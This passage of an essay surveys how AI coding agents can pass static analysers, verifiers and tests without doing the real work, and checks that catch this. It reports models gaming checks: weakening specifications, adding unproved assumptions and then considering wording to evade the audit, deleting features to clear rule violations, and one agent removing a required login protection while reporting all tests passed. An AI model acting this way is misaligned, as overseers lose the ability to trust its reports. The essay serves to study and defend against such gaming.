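Most static analysers let programmers mark code that the tool should stop reporting. This is a reasonable response to a false alarm, and some systems have agents do it. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning from the analyser SonarQube is genuine, then either repairs the code or suppresses the warning. The agent is instructed to prefer a comment that silences one line over an annotation that turns off a rule for a whole method or class, including any code added later. Even the comment silences every warning on its line, so it can hide a real fault on the same line as a false alarm.

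*AgenticTyper* (2026) has agents add type information to old projects. When an agent can't remove a type error without changing what the program does, it suppresses the error, explains why, and marks suspected bugs for a person to review. After each edit, the system compares the resulting JavaScript with the original and alerts the agent if behaviour might have changed.

Suppressions are more dangerous when nobody sees them. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found a security scanner that follows suppression comments without reporting that it skipped anything.

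A log in *Mid-Harness* (2026) shows how suppressing an error can pass for repairing it. A test suite failed to compile, and the agent could not edit the test files. A model acting as a judge compared two proposed fixes, both of which tried to make the test tool ignore that type of error. It gave 9 points to the one with a valid setting and 3 to the other. Suppressing the error may have been appropriate, but the judge's explanation covered only whether the fix would work, not whether the error pointed to a real problem.

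A developer can find suppressed warnings by running the analyser again with suppressions turned off and comparing the two reports. The second run takes little effort, but somebody has to judge each difference. None of these papers measures how often agents silence warnings in real pull requests.

### Specifications that say nothing

An agent that writes a formal specification can choose `ensures true`, a postcondition that every result satisfies, or `requires false`, a precondition that no input can meet. A verifier will accept a wrong program under either one.

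Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SpecRL* when they trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs. A model's answer earned 0.05 points if it contained readable Dafny code, another 0.15 if the code compiled, and another 0.30 if Dafny verified it. The remaining 0.50 depended on how much wrong behaviour the specification ruled out.

Under these rules alone, a vacuous specification would score 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would score only 0.20. The model might therefore learn to write vacuous specifications and take a long time to stop. SpecRL gives zero to these specifications and to any answer that alters the program or tells the verifier to assume something without proof.

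The rule catches only blatant cases. To detect weaker forms of the problem, SpecRL runs the program on sample inputs and replaces the outputs with wrong ones, which a good specification should reject. For example, a method might return the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Specification A applies only to non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every number. Specification B applies to all lists and also requires the result to be one of the list's numbers if the list isn't empty.

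| Input | Wrong result | Does A reject it? | Does B reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 14 | No | Yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 100 | No | Yes |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | 99 | No | No |

Both specifications pass the verifier, but A scores 0.625 and B scores 0.875. The model can still raise its score by adding the missing rule for empty lists.

Specifications in existing datasets can be weak too. For example, one program searches a list for a name. Its original specification required only that a matching item exist whenever the program reported one, so a program that always answered "not found" would satisfy it. That specification rejected two of eight wrong results, while one written by a SpecRL model rejected all eight.

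The results were modest on a benchmark of longer programs. The largest SpecRL model, with 7 billion parameters, produced verified answers in 10.4% of attempts, and its specifications rejected 24.3% of the wrong results. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.1 were 11.1% and 19.6%. Preparing the wrong results for 5,002 programs cost about $250, or five cents per program, but training the four models took about 3,160 GPU-hours.

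A specification that rejects every sampled wrong result may still allow others. It may also specify faulty behavior, because SpecRL treats whatever the program returns as correct.

### Trying wrong programs on the check

The same idea works for property tests, with no training involved. Someone could write three faulty versions of the export routine: one that returns an empty file, one that drops the last expense, and one that deletes line breaks from descriptions. If any of them passes the property tests, a property is missing or the generator is too narrow. This takes a few extra test runs and a little of a person's time. The person should choose the faults, because an agent might plant only faults that its own tests catch.

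Ma and colleagues similarly used deliberately empty proofs to examine one of their own checks. They were training models to write proof annotations and wanted to know whether a model's loop invariants were useful. The check inserts facts from a known proof into the program and uses the verifier to test whether the model's invariants are strong enough to establish them.

A fact inserted as another loop invariant can help to prove itself, because a verifier checking that the loop preserves its invariants may assume all of them at the start of each iteration. Programs whose own invariants were trivial passed most of these checks. Inserting each fact as a separate assertion instead cut these programs' pass rate to roughly a third of its previous level.

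### An audit that overrules the verifier

In those experiments, the model had to return the given specification unchanged, but untrained models often didn't. On DafnyBench, 10% to 45% of early submissions failed an audit of the finished program, depending on the model's size. A model may change a specification while tidying the code, without trying to cheat, but the verifier then certifies a different claim.

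The audit has two parts. The first extracts the specification from the submitted program and compares it with the original, ignoring layout and comments. The second looks for constructs that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, such as unchecked assumptions, and ignores any that the task's author included. The audit's verdict outranks the verifier's, and the scores make both kinds of shortcut worse than an honest partial proof:

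| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Proof that assumes what it should establish | −2 or lower |

The largest model's audit failures fell to near zero on DafnyBench and ended at 0.4% of submissions on the SWE-Proof tasks that require both a program and its proof.

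One training episode shows why the penalty for assumptions is so severe. The model worked out that the task's specification was impossible to satisfy and added an unchecked assumption, and the verifier then reported that everything was proved. After the audit penalised this, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

The comparison of specifications has a known right answer, but the search for assumptions depends on a complete list of forbidden constructs. If a model found a construct missing from the list, the reported failure rate could stay near zero while the model cheated. The researchers chose to audit the program instead of the model's reasoning, citing evidence that models learn to hide their intentions when training penalises revealing them.

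### A theorem with an extra assumption

Lean can list the axioms, or unproved assumptions, behind any theorem. Trail of Bits' September 2026 article *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows why that list is worth reading.

A Lean proof can settle some claims by running compiled code, which is called native evaluation. The proof then also relies on the compiler being correct. Trail of Bits, a security company, found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. Ordinary evaluation proved that a piece of text was empty, but native evaluation proved that it wasn't. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the researchers could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean displayed the result as checked.

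The kernel checked the proof correctly, but the proof relied on a false axiom. Native evaluation had added this axiom, which appeared in the theorem's list of axioms next to three standard ones.

Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and corrected the mismatch itself five days after the report. The fault affects all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the patch is in the first release candidate for 4.34.0. Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and doesn't report any agent exploiting it.

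One command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and a project could automatically reject any theorem that uses a non-standard one. This would also rule out legitimate uses of native evaluation. The list would not have revealed the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which affected running programs rather than proofs.

### A specification from someone else

A manager can keep the agent from weakening the rules for who may see each expense by writing them and not letting the agent edit them. This takes some of the manager's time, and someone still has to translate the rules into a test or a formal specification.

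*SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) uses a separate AI agent that can't see the tests to write a specification in Lean from the task description and the existing code. A second agent translates the tests into Lean, and a third connects them to the specification. If the tests and specification contradict each other, Lean can prove that no program satisfies both, and a developer can correct the tests before a coding agent starts work. In one of the paper's examples, an altered test led a coding agent to remove a login protection that the task required it to keep, and the agent reported that all the tests passed.

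To measure how well this works, they altered the tests for a collection of real programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the descriptions. They compared SpecGuard with a judge that read the description, code and tests and gave its opinion. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| | SpecGuard | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory tests reported | about 57% | about 60% |
| Contradictory tests accepted | 8.1% | 39.8% |
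| Contradictory tests, no verdict | 34.9% | 0% |
| Unaltered tests reported as contradictory | 6.0% | 2.3% |

The judge found slightly more of the contradictions. SpecGuard's advantages are that it usually reports when it can't reach a verdict, and that it produced a formal proof for 51.1% of the altered tasks.

A proof covers only the two translations. The researchers checked 60 of the proofs by hand and judged 52 faithful to the original task. False alarms may also be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where contradictory tests are less common than in the experiment. If one task in 20 had contradictory tests, these rates would produce about two false reports for every true one.

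Of 22 conflicts from recent GitHub projects, SpecGuard reported nine and proved eight of those nine. Each task in the main experiments could take up to an hour, which is long for a check between two rounds of work. The same model filled all three roles. Hiding the tests stops the first agent from copying a mistake in them, but both agents may still share a misunderstanding.

### Checks that block each other's shortcuts

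Regehr recommends combining checks so that the trivial way to pass one fails another. He used this approach to have Codex write a compiler component that determines, before a program runs, whether each bit of a number is 0, 1 or unknown. A transfer function does this for one operation, such as addition. It is sound if it never marks a bit as 0 or 1 when that could be wrong, and precise if it marks as many bits as it can.

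Take four-bit numbers, with a question mark for each unknown bit, and suppose the compiler knows only that two numbers are even. Both are then ???0. Their sum must also be even, so the best answer is ???0. Here are three possible answers:

| Answer | Bits claimed | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| ???? | 0 | Yes |
| ???0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0000 | 4 | No, since 2 + 4 = 6, which is 0110 |

If Codex had to pass only a soundness check, it could write a function that always answers ????, which is never wrong but gives the compiler no information. If the only goal were to claim as many bits as possible, the function could always answer 0000. When both checks are used and soundness is required, the best answer is ???0.

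Regehr gave Codex tools that measured both qualities. He says the resulting functions were better than any he had seen in a real compiler or in his group's earlier work with random search, though his essay gives no figures. He hadn't limited the size of the code, and Codex wrote large functions with many special cases. A function for four-bit numbers could even pass both checks by storing every answer in a table. Each number has 3^4 = 81 possible patterns of known and unknown bits, so the table would need 81^2 = 6,561 entries, one for each pair. Limiting the code size would prevent this.

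SpecRL relies on a similar pair of checks, and Huang and colleagues tested the effect of removing each one. With both, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's specifications rejected 22.2% of the wrong results, and 4.4% of its answers passed the verifier. Without the reward for verification, the specifications rejected 29.4%, but the share of verified answers fell below the 1.7% that the model had achieved before this training. A specification can easily reject wrong results if it can reject correct ones too. Without the reward for rejecting wrong results, the specifications rejected only 19.1%.

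In *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents that had to repair violations of a project's rules sometimes deleted the feature that contained the violation. Claude Sonnet did this in 31 of 125 runs when working alone. Feedback from an external checker made little difference to Sonnet (29 runs), while Claude Haiku's deletions rose from 13 to 19. Claude Fable deleted the feature in 17 runs with this feedback, but in none when the checker also looked for deletions. The deletion check helped all three models, although Fable's improvement came from only a few pull requests.

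Adding a second check doesn't always block the shortcuts that the first allows. For example, if tests must pass on the current program and detect its mutants, an agent can meet both requirements by writing tests that record the program's current output.

Each extra check takes time to build and run, and agents also need to know what to do when checks disagree. Regehr advises telling agents which requirements are firm and which are flexible. For instance, a change might be rejected if it fails a test but accepted if it only makes the program slightly slower.

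### Mistakes that code and tests share

A model that writes both the code and the tests can make the same mistake in each without intending to cheat. Suppose an agent forgets to handle line breaks in 20% of the export routines it writes, and leaves line breaks out of the tests for 60% of them. If these omissions are independent, 12% of the routines have the fault and tests that miss it. If the agent always leaves line breaks out of the tests when it has forgotten them in the code, the figure rises to 20%, which is every faulty routine.

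Shi and colleagues found systematic gaps in model-written tests. The tests covered the relevant true-or-false inputs in over 93% of cases, but scored only 0.10 out of 1 for testing exception-handling code. Tests of simple functions had similar gaps, so complexity alone doesn't explain them. Tests written by people also tend to concentrate on normal inputs.

In the same study, about a fifth of the tests failed to compile or run successfully, and 15.6% of those failures involved a wrong expected result. These mistakes were detected because the code under test came from existing projects and returned a different result. If the same model had written the code and made the same mistake there, the tests would have passed. The models wrote only the tests, so the study didn't measure how often this happens.

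Using a second model to write the tests costs more, and that model may miss similar faults. It's safer to include some checks that no model wrote for the task, such as a sanitizer, a published set of examples or an established program that reads the same file format. For the expense application, someone could export an expense with a line break in its description and open the file in a spreadsheet program.
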